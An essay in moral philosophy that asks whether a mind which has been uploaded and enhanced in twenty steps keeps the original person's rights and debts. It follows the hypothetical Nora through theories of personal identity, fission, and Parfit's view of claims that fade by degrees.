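# Whether a mind that has been radically transformed keeps the moral claims of its earlier self

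## What does it mean for a changed mind to keep a moral claim?

People change a great deal, and moral philosophers have long asked how far their rights and obligations outlast the change. Two familiar cases are the criminal who has reformed over several decades and the patient whose dementia has erased all memory of the instructions she once gave her doctors. Uploading and radical enhancement would raise the same question about much larger changes. An upload is a mind that runs on a computer, made by copying the structure and working of a person's brain. Radical enhancement raises mental abilities far beyond anything humans have had. A mind that had gone through both might have little in common with the person it came from, and it is unclear what it could still demand in that person's name, or what others could demand of it.

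In a hypothetical case, Nora's employer knowingly poisoned her, causing her five years of pain, and owes her $200,000. Nora also borrowed $50,000 from her brother, defrauded a client of $20,000, and left instructions to destroy her diaries unread. Engineers then uploaded her and enhanced the upload in twenty steps. The resulting mind remembers little of Nora's life, has different values, and can do far more than she could. "The successor" here means this mind, whether or not it is Nora.

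Nora's case involves a wrong she suffered, a debt, a guilty act and a wish. The employer owes something to Nora, and Nora owes something to her brother and her client. It is less clear who owes what to whom over the diaries.

### The parts of a claim

A moral claim is something one party owes to a particular being, and failing to provide it wrongs that being. The standard analysis goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. To paraphrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. So a claim has a holder (A), a bearer of the duty (B) and a content (what B must do). It also has a ground, the fact that makes the thing due.

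| | Holder | Bearer | Content | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoning | Nora | Employer | Pay $200,000 | Harm the employer knowingly caused |
| The loan | Brother | Nora | Repay $50,000 | Nora's agreement to repay |
| The fraud | Client | Nora | Return $20,000 | Nora's deception |
| The diaries | Nora | Whoever agreed to destroy them | Destroy them unread | That person's undertaking |

The last row is the least certain. If a solicitor promised Nora to burn the diaries, the solicitor owes it to her to do so. If she only left a note in a drawer asking for this, perhaps no one has a duty to do it.

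The words "to A" matter most in the definition, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1970) showed why in *The Nature and Value of Rights*. He imagined Nowheresville, where people are kind and do their duty but have no rights against one another. Whatever they promise or borrow, they owe performance to a sovereign alone. When two motorists collide there, neither has a grievance against the other, whoever was at fault. An employer who poisoned a worker would have broken a rule, and might even pay up, but the worker could not complain that the employer had wronged her. Some of our own duties are not owed to any particular person. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly without wronging any particular poor person. But breaking a duty to someone wrongs that person and normally calls for apology and compensation.

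Almost everybody will feel that Nora's employer should not get to keep the $200,000 just because she has changed. But that feeling does not settle whether the employer owes the money to her successor, since a judge could instead order it to pay the full amount into a fund for poisoned workers.

The fact that the successor would benefit also does not settle whether it keeps Nora's claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, your spouse has a winning lottery ticket. You may have a strong interest in the lottery paying your spouse, but only your spouse has a right to the payment. Similarly, the successor may badly want $200,000 for computing time, but so may a stranger with no claim to the money. Interests may still be necessary for having rights. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that only beings with interests can hold rights,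 because nobody can represent or benefit a thing that has no good of its own. On that view, a successor without desires or aims could hold no claims, whether Nora's or its own.

Claims also differ from authority, which is a right to make decisions that others are bound to follow. A ship's captain has authority over a midshipman and can create new duties for him by giving an order. A creditor's only power over the debtor is to release him from the debt. The successor might therefore keep every claim Nora had without gaining a right to govern anyone.

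Feinberg observed that a person can have a claim without knowing about it. A careless driver, for example, still owes compensation to a victim whom the crash left with amnesia. So the successor's forgetting the poisoning does not by itself cancel what the employer owes. Knowing about the poisoning also does little to show that the successor has a claim. Feinberg noted that any bystander can assert that an umbrella is yours, but only you or your representative can lay claim to it. Similarly, a successor that had read Nora's medical files could assert that the employer owed Nora money, as any historian could, but the dispute is over whether the successor can demand the money as its own.

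Moral claims also differ in their grounds. An employee's claim to wages rests on a contract, whereas a child's claim against abuse does not depend on any agreement. If the successor can suffer, it presumably has its own claim against torture, and would have one even if Nora had never lived. It is harder to say whether the successor keeps claims that rest on an event in Nora's life.

### Being the same and being similar

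Whether the successor holds Nora's claims may depend on whether it is the same person as Nora, but "the same person" has two meanings. It can mean numerically identical, which is being one and the same individual at two times, or it can mean very similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* illustrates the difference with identical twins, who may be alike in almost everything but are still two people. One individual can also change a great deal. When friends say that a reformed drinker is a different person now, they mean that he is unlike his old self, and he still owes the mortgage he took out before he changed. So even a great difference between Nora and the successor does not prove that Nora no longer exists.

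Many philosophers explain numerical identity, or whatever else matters in survival, by links between mental states. They distinguish psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness is the number and strength of the direct links between a mind at two times, such as memories, intentions and traits, so it comes in degrees. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, and it can hold even when no direct links remain between the two ends of the chain.

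The classic illustration comes from Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher of the eighteenth century. A boy steals fruit from an orchard. Years later, as a brave young officer, he captures an enemy standard, and he still remembers the orchard. Later again, as an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the orchard completely. If direct memory were what made someone the same person, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, yet the general would not be the boy. Identity cannot work like that: if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Continuity avoids the contradiction, because the chain runs from general to officer to boy whether or not the general can recall the fruit. (Memory is not the only link, of course. The boy's daring may well have survived in the general.)

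Nora's twenty steps follow the same pattern. Suppose, as an arbitrary figure, that each step preserves 85 percent of the remaining direct links to the original Nora. Each stage is then strongly connected to the one before it, and no single step looks catastrophic, but after twenty steps only about 4 percent of the links remain (0.85^20). Nora's claims have an unbroken path to the successor if they follow continuity, but if they follow connectedness, nearly all the links they depended on have gone, with no identifiable step at which they were lost.

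### Four changes in one

The move from Nora to the successor combines four changes that could each happen alone, and they raise different doubts.

Uploading gives the mind a new physical basis. It could leave every memory intact, but it might still end Nora's existence if people are essentially living organisms, as one of several rival theories of survival holds. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's inner causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. A company that trained such a model on Nora's diaries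 would have violated her instructions and would not have uploaded her, even if the model wrote movingly about the poisoning. Even a good emulation may fall short of duplicating a brain. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, distinguishes simulating a brain from duplicating one and argues that simulations share only a mathematical structure with the brain.

All this is still a long way off. The largest whole-brain wiring map so far covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) stresses that nobody has uploaded even a fly and that such a map omits, among other things, the exact strength of each connection. The largest human sample mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of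 the brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the emulation of a whole human brain a few decades away.

Lost or altered memories and values are a separate matter. Dementia and old age cause them without any computer, so we have plenty of experience with them. These changes reduce connectedness and can put the later mind in conflict with the earlier one. For example, the successor might find Nora's diaries fascinating and want to publish them.

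A mind can gain abilities without forgetting anything. An enhanced Nora might remember her whole life in perfect detail and differ only in thinking a thousand times faster. It is hard to see why speed alone would change who holds a claim. It might make a payment worth less to her, since a mind that can earn $200,000 in a minute has little use for the employer's cheque. But an employer normally still has to compensate an injured worker who has since become rich.

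Finally, a file can be copied, so Nora might have two successors with equally good links to her. Philosophers call this fission. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a surgeon transplants one half of a woman's brain into each of her two sisters, and both resulting people are fully continuous with her. Two people cannot both be numerically identical to one, and choosing either would be arbitrary, which suggests that neither is the original woman. Yet each has everything an ordinary survivor has, except being the only one. If Nora had two such successors, her employer would face two equally qualified claimants to a single debt of $200,000.

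### What can become of a claim

Suppose Nora has just one successor, and it asks the employer for the money. Her claim may have stayed with the same holder, passed to a new holder as an inheritance does, or lapsed.

If the successor is Nora, the simplest answer is that she still has her claim. If the successor is somebody new, the claim may have passed to it, much as a claim to unpaid wages can pass to a worker's heirs. When the claim is to money, the successor can end up with the same amount either way. As Nora, it would collect $200,000 and owe $70,000, leaving $130,000. As sole heir to her whole estate, it would also end up with $130,000, because an estate ordinarily pays its debts before the heirs take their share.

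Nora could forgive her employer, but an heir probably could not do so in her place. Nora could also change her mind about the diaries, release the solicitor from the promise and read them, whereas an heir who did the same would be overriding a dead woman's instructions.

But a claim might stay with Nora even though she no longer exists. Feinberg defended something close to this in the 1974 essay. A promise about what will happen after the promisee's death falls due when the promisee dies. Feinberg thought the most accurate description of this was that some of the dead person's interests survive and ground claims that proxies can press. He admitted that this sounds paradoxical and that one could say instead that the duty survives while the right does not. If he was right, the successor might press Nora's claim for her, as an executor would, without owning it.

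Such claims may still lapse in time. Feinberg held that we owe it to the Kennedy brothers not to spread damaging lies about them among their contemporaries, but that we should avoid malicious lies about Nero more for the sake of people who now want the truth than for Nero's sake. When a claim lapses in this sense, there is no longer anyone who can be wronged, though other reasons to act may remain.

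The four matters in Nora's case need not all be settled the same way. The money might pass to the successor while the wish about the diaries remains Nora's. With the loan and the fraud, the people who hold the claims, her brother and her client, have not changed, and the doubt is whether anyone is left for them to claim against. Feinberg pointed out that if death cancelled promises, nobody would bother with wills or life insurance. Similarly, if uploading cancelled debts, nobody would lend to a person who planned to upload, and anyone deep enough in debt would have a reason to upload. This is a good argument against letting such debts lapse, but it doesn't settle whether the successor should pay as Nora or out of her estate.

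## Is an uploaded or greatly enhanced mind still the same person?

Whether the successor would pay Nora's debts as Nora depends on whether she survived, and philosophers disagree about what survival requires. She had to survive both the upload and the twenty enhancements, and most theories of personal identity imply different answers for the two. The last column of the table assumes that the engineers enhanced Nora without uploading her first.

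| What Nora's survival consists in | Does she survive uploading? | Does she survive enhancement? |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits | Yes, if there is only one upload | Yes, if no single step breaks the chain |
| The life of a biological organism | No | Yes, while the organism lives, whatever it forgets |
| The same brain continuing to support consciousness | No | Yes, if enough of the brain remains |
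| A pattern of information | Yes, even in several copies | Doubtful, because the pattern changes |
| A further fact, such as a soul | Possibly, but nobody could tell | Possibly, but nobody could tell |

### What the theories require

The most popular account of survival is psychological continuity. An upload's mental states would resemble Nora's and depend on them causally, much as her states today depend on those she had yesterday. Most defenders of the account think this is enough for Nora to survive, provided there is only one upload. Enhancement is riskier. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider 2020) points out that a radical change to someone's memories or personality could break the continuity.

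Olson rejects this account in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, starting from the idea that we seem to be animals. When you look in a mirror, you see an animal exactly your size. A scanner can damage or destroy an animal but cannot turn it into information, and no computer was ever an embryo, as we were. On this view, Nora stayed behind, alive or dead, whatever the computer did next. David DeGrazia defended a similar biological view in *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005).

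Surgeons have grafted fetal neurons into the brains of people with Huntington's disease, and *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (Walker, 2008) discusses trying the same in healthy adults to make them more intelligent. On the biological view, a patient who woke from such an operation with a vast intellect and no memories would still be the same individual, because they would still be the same organism.

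Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) argues that we survive as long as enough of the same brain can still support consciousness. On this view, a patient with advanced dementia who can feel pain still exists, but a person whose brain has permanently lost the capacity for consciousness does not, even if her body is alive. Uploading does not preserve the person, because it leaves the brain behind. Grafted neurons do not threaten survival. Implants are harder to judge, because a chip that takes over the work of some neurons may improve the mind while leaving less of the brain to support it.

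Many enthusiasts for uploading think that a person is a pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts for years while the molecules come and go. A computer could carry the same pattern, so on this view a person could survive uploading. Enhancement is harder to account for because its purpose is to change the pattern. Olson argues that a pattern cannot change, because moving chairs from a square into a circle replaces one pattern with another. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, answers that a novel remains the same novel when its author revises it. That may be true, but a manuscript that keeps one sentence in a hundred is surely a different book. Anyone who thinks Nora is a pattern has to explain which parts of it she could not lose.

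Finally, identity may be a further fact beyond everything about a person's body and psychology, such as having the same indivisible soul. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) illustrates the appeal of this view with an imagined operation that replaces half your brain with silicon circuits. Somebody will wake up with many of your traits, and it seems that this person will either be you or not, with nothing in between. If this view is right, there is no limit in principle to the changes Nora could survive, because her identity does not consist in her traits. But she might also cease to exist during a trivial change without anyone knowing.

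Asking the successor whether it is Nora would not settle the question, because an upload with all her memories would believe it was Nora whichever theory was true, as Turner and Schneider observe of uploads in general. Nor could the successor work out the answer by being more intelligent. Weir argues that no amount of computing can derive a further fact about identity from physical and psychological facts that are logically independent of it. This is a reply to writers who hope we could use a superintelligent machine to learn which procedures preserve identity.

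### Could Nora survive the upload?

The best-known argument that a person could survive uploading comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In his example, a surgeon replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Dave survives the first month, since otherwise the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people without their noticing. Each later month is like the first, so after 100 months he is still Dave, now with a wholly artificial brain. If the rate makes no difference, he would also survive if the surgeon finished in hours, in minutes or all at once. Replacing the whole brain at once amounts to destructive uploading, so Dave would survive that too.

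Weir objects that surviving the early replacements does not guarantee surviving the later ones. You could probably survive with a Lego brick in place of 1 percent of your brain, since people survive comparable head injuries, but you could not survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, perform the neurons' functions, but this difference helps only if preserving those functions preserves the person, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

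Goldwater attacks the final stage, arguing that replacing parts inside a skull does not transmit anything. Replacing the fibres of a letter one by one is not faxing it, and in the same way, someone whose brain is rebuilt in silicon in place is a cyborg, not an upload. This matters for Nora because her engineers copied her, so she did not undergo slow replacement, even if Chalmers is right about what it preserves.

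Chalmers also gave an argument that an upload is not the same person. If a scanner made a digital copy of Dave and left him unharmed, the copy would not be Dave, and it is hard to see how killing him afterwards could make it him. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider, uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* as an example. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays for a scan and expects to wake up in an android body. To his horror, he is still lying in the scanner, and the android gets his possessions and legal identity. Schneider concludes that to survive, a person must keep the same pattern and also follow a continuous path through space and time, which an upload does not.

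Suppose the British and Austrian Wittgenstein Societies each have a scan of Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British want only a replica to question about his work, because they feel that Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrians want Wittgenstein himself back, to attract foreign visitors. Yet the two societies could do nothing differently to get these different results. Olson thinks the underlying problem in such puzzles is that people are material things. A dog, for example, cannot be sent by telegraph, because a material thing can replace its matter only bit by bit, as our bodies do, and not all at once.

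Someone who thinks people are patterns will deny Olson's premise, and Goldwater argues that believers in uploading have to deny it. Uploading could save Nora only if a mind is an abstract thing that can exist in many places at once, like a novel, which survives the burning of its manuscript if any copy remains. If a mind is more like a painting, a scan is little comfort once the original has burned.

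*Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) suggests that a person is like both a type and a token. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, philosophers would say that the page has twenty tokens of a single type. Uploading destroys the token but preserves the type. To show that the type is worth saving, Walker imagines that you are about to have a stroke that will wipe out many of your memories and dull your mind. Aliens offer to make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies can survive. Most people Walker has asked would keep the replica. He stipulates that the choice is purely selfish, so concern for family cannot explain it.

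Olson imagines a case that supports the opposite view. Kidnappers will scan his brain harmlessly, create a computer person from the scan, and then torture either him or the computer person. He would rather they tortured the computer person, and he suspects that if he were completely selfish he would not care about its welfare. Walker can accept the preference, because the man in the scanner is the same type and the same token as Olson, while the upload is only the same type, but the indifference is harder for him to accept. I would not put much weight on either reaction.

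Walker informally polled students and friends about a teleporter that destroys and rebuilds the traveller, and most said they would refuse to step into it. Olson admits he is not very confident.

In another of Walker's cases, people learn that aliens have secretly replaced everyone's body with an exact replica every night. Probably hardly anyone would conclude that they were born that morning and that their children belong to somebody else, but people would have strong practical reasons to carry on as before whether or not they had survived the night. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, think such practices partly make up identity. They compare uploading to the reincarnation of the Dalai Lama, which depends on a community's belief that the same person has returned. They also distinguish whether the original person goes on having experiences from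 whether others should give the upload the same roles, rights and duties. A community can decide who gets Nora's rights and duties, but it is much less plausible that its decision could make her wake up in the computer.

### Could she survive the enhancement?

Even if the upload was Nora, the twenty enhancements might still have ended her existence. The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries about changes of this size. Blackford reports in *Destiny and Desire* (2021) that Agar welcomes improvements to levels at or near those humans can already reach, but rejects improvements that go far beyond them.

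One of Agar's reasons concerns autobiographical memory, our memory of events in our own lives. According to a summary of the argument published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the brain keeps outlines of the past rather than recording it like a video camera. We fill in these outlines using our background knowledge, skills and present concerns. Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, reportedly forgot that he had been president. Agar speculates that Reagan still had the outlines but had lost the knowledge he needed to fill them in.

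Radical enhancement could have a similar effect by changing what seems worth remembering. A 120-kilometre bike ride is an achievement for a human, but an enhanced mind might find it as forgettable as we find a walk to the shops. Agar gives the example of Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*. As she gains enhancements, including the power to switch off pain at will, she cares less and less about who she used to be. A successor with that power might know from the medical files that Nora was in pain for five years but have little idea why it mattered so much to her.

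Agar claims only that radical enhancement could cut us off from our past, and that we would be wise not to risk it. Even so, he infers rather quickly that a mind that doesn't care about its past won't remember it. Someone who never thinks about her school exams can usually recall them when a friend asks, and a mind with a better memory than ours could do so more easily. If the successor can remember Nora's life but doesn't want to, the link is still there. The argument is stronger on what Turner and Schneider call the narrative view, on which a person also needs an integrated story of her life. The successor could have a perfect recording of Nora's life and still not treat it as part of its own story.

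Walker's 2008 paper takes up a blunter worry from Aristotle, who thought you should not wish for your friend to become a god, because she would no longer be the same person and so would not be around to enjoy it. If the same is true of radical enhancement, Nora consented to being replaced by her successor, not to becoming it. Walker answers that we may be picturing the change as sudden. If your friend grew slightly wiser every day for decades, she would not seem to have died on any particular day. A baby also changes enormously as it gradually grows into an adult.

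Growing up is a useful but limited comparison. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) notes that adults generally remember nothing from before their third birthday. They also care about different things from toddlers and can do far more. Yet a child does not cease to exist by growing up, so a person can survive forgetting, new values and new abilities, even when they come together.

But theorists disagree about why you are the same individual as that baby. Olson would say you are the same organism, and McMahan would say you have the same brain. The successor is not Nora's organism and does not have her brain, so both philosophers can accept that children survive growing up and deny that Nora survived. The comparison helps the successor most if survival depends on psychological continuity, but even then it is weak for the start of life, because a newborn has few memories or intentions to pass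 on.

A toddler also has much less to lose. Brennan uses this to argue that large enhancements would threaten identity less in infancy, when a child has only a basic sense of self and few settled values. Nora had a brother, a grievance against her employer and firm views about her diaries. Losing all that may be worse than losing a toddler's memories, but it does not follow that Nora stopped existing while the toddler survived.

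Walker also questions whether the change has to be slow. He imagines islanders whose babies turn into adults overnight at two days old, already fluent in the language and familiar with the culture. It would be strange to tell the islanders that each of them had replaced a dead infant. Walker offers this as a question for further thought, not as a proof, but it suggests that a sudden change does not by itself end the person, at least where the same organism lives through it.

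### Does the route matter?

On the psychological account, the speed of a transformation can determine whether the person remains the same. Suppose, slightly more pessimistically than before, that each of Nora's twenty steps keeps 80 percent of the remaining direct links, and that any step that keeps less than half breaks the chain of continuity. After twenty steps, the chain is intact, though only about 1.2 percent of the original links remain (0.8^20). If the engineers had jumped straight to the same final state, that single step would have kept only 1.2 percent and broken the chain. They could have combined three steps into one, which would keep 51 percent, but not four, which would keep 41 percent.

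This means that two minds could be exactly alike, with the same few memories of Nora, and yet only the one that took the slow route would be her. That is hard to believe if we look only at the final result, but history does matter to the identity of other things. A perfect forgery of a painting is still a forgery because of where it came from. Unlike the jump, the slow route also has a mind at each stage that remembers most of what the previous one cared about and can decide whether to go on. If Nora disliked what she was becoming at step seven, she could stop.

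Brennan also favours small steps, but would spread them over generations so that no individual ends up more than moderately enhanced relative to a baseline that doctors measure at the age of two or later. Dividing Nora's change into twenty steps does not meet that standard, because she undergoes all twenty.

The arithmetic counts all links equally, although losing your love for your brother matters more than forgetting his phone number. It also assumes that the upload itself lost nothing and that every step removes the same share of the remaining links. If the engineers had protected a tenth of the links throughout, about 11 percent would have survived instead of 1.2 percent. Setting the threshold at one half is also a choice, and even the slow route would fail with a threshold of 85 percent.

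There may be no correct threshold. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025), which builds on Derek Parfit's work, describes a teleporter that makes small mistakes. You clearly survive if it changes your favourite ice cream, and Angela Merkel clearly does not if it turns her into Donald Trump. Karpus and Strasser argue that somewhere in between, whether the traveller is the same person has no definite answer, and it is better to ask how much of the person continues. On that approach, the difference between 51 and 41 percent does not decide whether Nora survives, and most of her is gone by either route.

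### Wanting to become posthuman

The lack of a clear threshold also causes trouble for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human minds and bodies. Many want to become posthuman, meaning so heavily enhanced that they would no longer be clearly human. Weir argues that their argument for wanting this and their argument that it is possible rest on opposed views of identity.

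People who want to become posthuman hope to escape death and enjoy a far better life. They think this is possible because they believe a person is nothing more than certain patterns or continuities, which a computer could preserve. But if that is all a person is, whether you survive may depend on how much continuity we decide to require. Parfit concluded that identity, understood this way, cannot matter as much as we usually think. If identity is instead a further fact beyond these continuities, your survival can matter as much as you always thought, but you have no good reason to expect to wake up in the computer.

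One response is that we should transfer the value we place on survival to the continuities. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives the example of someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces. She should keep loving cubes, and so start valuing solids with six square faces. Weir instead imagines someone who treasures amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. She could reasonably value it less.

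Whether psychological continuity is enough, even if the transformed mind is not the same person, depends on what someone wants from survival. A person who likes amethyst for its colour loses nothing on learning that it is quartz. Similarly, someone who mainly wants her memories kept and her plans carried out can get much of that from continuity alone. But someone who wants to enjoy the posthuman future herself may feel cheated, and transhumanist writing often appeals to that wish.

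Transhumanists could instead give up on personal survival and try to create enhanced minds that continue parts of their own. Weir doubts that many people would find this attractive, and would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. People who value these continuities have reason to preserve as many as possible, and people who believe in a further fact about identity have reason to avoid drastic changes, which might accidentally replace them with someone else. Weir concludes that in either case the sensible enhancements are modest, unlike Nora's twenty steps.

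The successor's lawyers would face a similar difficulty in pursuing Nora's employer. Their best argument that Nora survived would be that identity is only a matter of continuity. But the more identity seems to depend on where we draw a line, the stranger it is that a $200,000 debt should depend on it.

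## Must the later mind be the same person to hold the earlier one's claims?

The successor's lawyers could stop arguing about identity and say that their client has Nora's claim whether or not it is Nora. An heir can collect a dead woman's wages without being her, but the heir gets them through a will or an inheritance law. The lawyers would be saying something stronger, that the successor has the claim because of the way its mind grew out of hers. The usual argument for this uses a puzzle about dividing a person in two.

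### The fission argument

Some people lose the use of half their brain through a stroke or injury and survive with little psychological change. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Derek Parfit asks what would follow if either half could support a whole mental life.

1. You would survive if surgeons moved your brain into a body just like yours.
2. You would survive with only half your brain.
3. So you would survive if surgeons destroyed one half and moved the other. One person would wake up, and it would be you.
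4. Now the surgeons move both halves, each into its own body. Two people wake up, and each is related to you exactly as the lone survivor was.
5. As with the two sisters in the earlier example, they cannot both be you and nothing favours either, so neither is you.
6. Your relation to the lone survivor contained everything that matters in survival. Your relation to each of the two is the same in itself, so it contains everything that matters too.
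7. So you can have everything that matters in survival when nobody alive afterwards is you, and identity is not what matters.

Parfit argues that it is no great loss if neither of the two resulting people is you, since the only reason you are not one of them is that there is another. He compares this to a community where every birth produces twins and where children suffer badly if a sibling's death leaves them alone. One year some mothers have triplets. These children have no twin, but only because each has two siblings, so it would be silly for their parents to grieve.

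Someone who thinks we are animals may reject the first step, because a brain being transplanted is not obviously an animal. The philosopher David Lewis rejected the fifth step because he thought that two people had shared your body all along, so both could survive the operation.

Parfit also has an argument that doesn't involve fission. Surgeons could replace your brain cells with replicas a hundredth at a time, much as in Dave's case, or they could remove all the cells before inserting any replicas. If survival requires the same brain, you survive the hundred operations but not the single one, though the same new cells end up in the same places. Parfit thinks the order of removing and inserting cannot matter in itself, so if your ceasing to exist consists only in that difference, it does not matter either. A defender of uploading could say much the same about scanning a brain instead of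 replacing it slowly.

The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that small facts can matter because of what they add up to. He argued that if something matters only when its parts do, and everything consists of particles, then nothing matters. Parfit answered that he had in mind a closer relation than the one between particles and people. Someone who understood the word "person" and knew every fact about a person's bodily and mental continuities could work out whether that person had survived, but nobody could work out all the relevant facts about a person just from knowing English and how particles moved.

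"What matters" here means only whatever gives you a reason for special concern about your own future. Such a reason does not create a debt, so Nora may have strong reasons to care about the successor even if it has no right to her money.

Still, a similar argument works for debts. If a single upload would hold Nora's claim, it would be very odd for the employer to be released because a technician in another country secretly started a second copy. The second copy changes neither what the employer did nor anything about the first upload. So if one upload can hold the claim, it probably does not need to be the only one, and then it does not need to be numerically identical to Nora.

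Money differs from concern in that Nora could care fully about both uploads, but the employer would have to pay twice to pay both in full. An upload's relation to Nora might therefore determine whether it has a claim, while the number of other uploads affects how much it can collect.

### Can a claim fade?

If identity is not what matters, we are left with continuity and connectedness, and connectedness comes in degrees. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit asked in 1973 how this might affect morality. He calls the further-fact view of identity the Simple View. On the opposing Complex View, identity consists in bodily and psychological continuities, much as a nation's survival consists in the continuity of its people and political system. Once we know what happened to the people and the government after the Norman Conquest, there is nothing more to find out about whether the nation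 survived.

An all-or-nothing word can apply to a relation that comes in degrees. Your mother and your fourth cousin are both your relatives, but your mother is a much closer one. Most of us think we have stronger duties to close relatives than to remote ones, and perhaps none to the most remote. Parfit generalises this. He assumes, without defending it, that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to say that it matters less, and in extreme cases not at all. He applies this assumption mainly to punishment and promises, but we can also apply it to Nora. The fewer links there are between the woman the employer poisoned and the mind that asks for the money, the less it may matter whether this mind gets it.

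Parfit distinguishes two effects the Complex View might have on a moral principle. It might change the principle's scope (the cases it covers) or its weight (how much it counts in those cases).

Most people accept that a benefit to one person does not compensate another for a burden. If we came to see the parts of a life as a little like separate lives, we might extend this principle and say that a benefit to an adult does not compensate the child he once was for hardship. Paying the successor for Nora's five years of pain would then be a bit like paying a stranger.

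A change of weight would affect ordinary cases as well, because if identity is a shallower fact than we thought, it is shallower even between today and tomorrow. Parfit imagines that we can help only one of two people. Helping the first would relieve more suffering, but the second has suffered more in the past, so a believer in fair shares might choose the second. Few of us reason this way about nations, letting people suffer more today to even out the miseries of earlier centuries. If a person's life is like a nation's history, perhaps we should relieve as much suffering as we can. In that case, the employer's $200,000 should go wherever it would do the most good, and this would have been true even when Nora was in hospital with every memory intact.

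Parfit says the Complex View supports such conclusions, but he means only that it makes them more plausible than the Simple View does, not that it entails them. Anything that makes sense for successive generations also makes sense for successive selves, and it perhaps makes sense to think that we inherit our parents' commitments. The successor's lawyers could therefore accept the Complex View, call their client a later self of Nora's, and argue that later selves inherit the claims of earlier ones.

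They would also have a good objection to letting claims fade by degrees. On the earlier figures, each of Nora's twenty steps keeps 80 percent of the remaining links. If the debt shrank in proportion, the employer would owe $160,000 after one step, about $65,500 after five and about $2,300 after twenty, which would give it a reason to delay. Worse, if its poison destroyed memories, the employer would owe less for doing more damage.

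Parfit is not committed to that arithmetic, because a less important claim could still be a claim to the whole $200,000 that is more easily outweighed. If the employer had only $200,000 left, and three other poisoned workers had hardly changed since their injuries, Nora's successor might have to wait until they were paid. This is less absurd, but the successor would still have lower priority because of changes that the poison itself might have caused.

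### Do we need a deep fact about identity?

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*, doubts that our concern for persons ever rested on a deep fact. Hardly anyone uses a theory about souls to conclude that her own future matters. We care about whole lives because of what we do with them. People marry, take out thirty-year mortgages and start books that will take twenty years to write. Adams borrows an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf about small children, who have only weak psychological links to the adults they will become. If parents' love faded along with those links, they would have no reason to make a child unhappy today for the sake of an adult they loved so little. In practice, parents take on the child's whole life as a project, and children learn to see their own lives the same way.

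This answer is convincing for ordinary lives, where nobody thinks an injured worker's claim weakens as she ages. But Adams limits it in two ways that bear on Nora's case. He says that his concern need not vary with the normal changes of a human life, but that a radical enough loss of connectedness might put a future outside his project altogether. He also accepts that if people often split and fused, it might no longer make sense to treat pasts and futures as ours in the way we do now. A mind that has lost nearly 99 percent of its direct links to Nora, and that engineers can copy at will, falls well outside the practices he defends.

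Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, accepts Parfit's conclusions about identity and self-concern but denies that they change morality. The dispute concerns what philosophers call the separateness of persons. You may accept a painful operation now for the sake of your own later health, but a surgeon may not impose that pain on you for the sake of somebody else's health. Parfit's view seems to weaken this distinction by making your later self more like another person.

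Steuwer answers that continuity unifies a whole life and does not come in degrees. If it were graded by the weakest connection between successive stages of a life, someone who drifted from one way of life to another would count as more continuous than St Paul, as long as they never changed as much at once as he did in his conversion. This seems wrong for a relation that is supposed to unify a life over the long run, since Paul's life had a clear direction apart from that one sudden change.

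Our self-concern doesn't seem to follow connectedness either. If you learned that someone would torture you after you had developed Alzheimer's disease, you would presumably be about as horrified as if you were going to be tortured while healthy. A young woman from a working-class family may expect university to change her a great deal, but it would be odd for her to discount the benefits because her later self will be less connected to her present one. Parfit argued that we care about keeping our memories and our character. Steuwer replies that wanting to avoid a change is different from caring less about yourself once it has happened. Similarly, parents want their children to be successful and happy, but still love them if they are neither.

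If Steuwer is right, the successor can hold Nora's claim in full as long as the psychological chain between them is unbroken, however few direct links remain. But the Alzheimer's example supports this less than it seems to, because the patient still has your brain and body, and either might explain the horror. McMahan, who ties survival to the brain, believes we have reason to be concerned about a future self with dementia even when the chain has broken. The successor has neither Nora's brain nor her body, so our reactions to dementia can't be used to support its claim.

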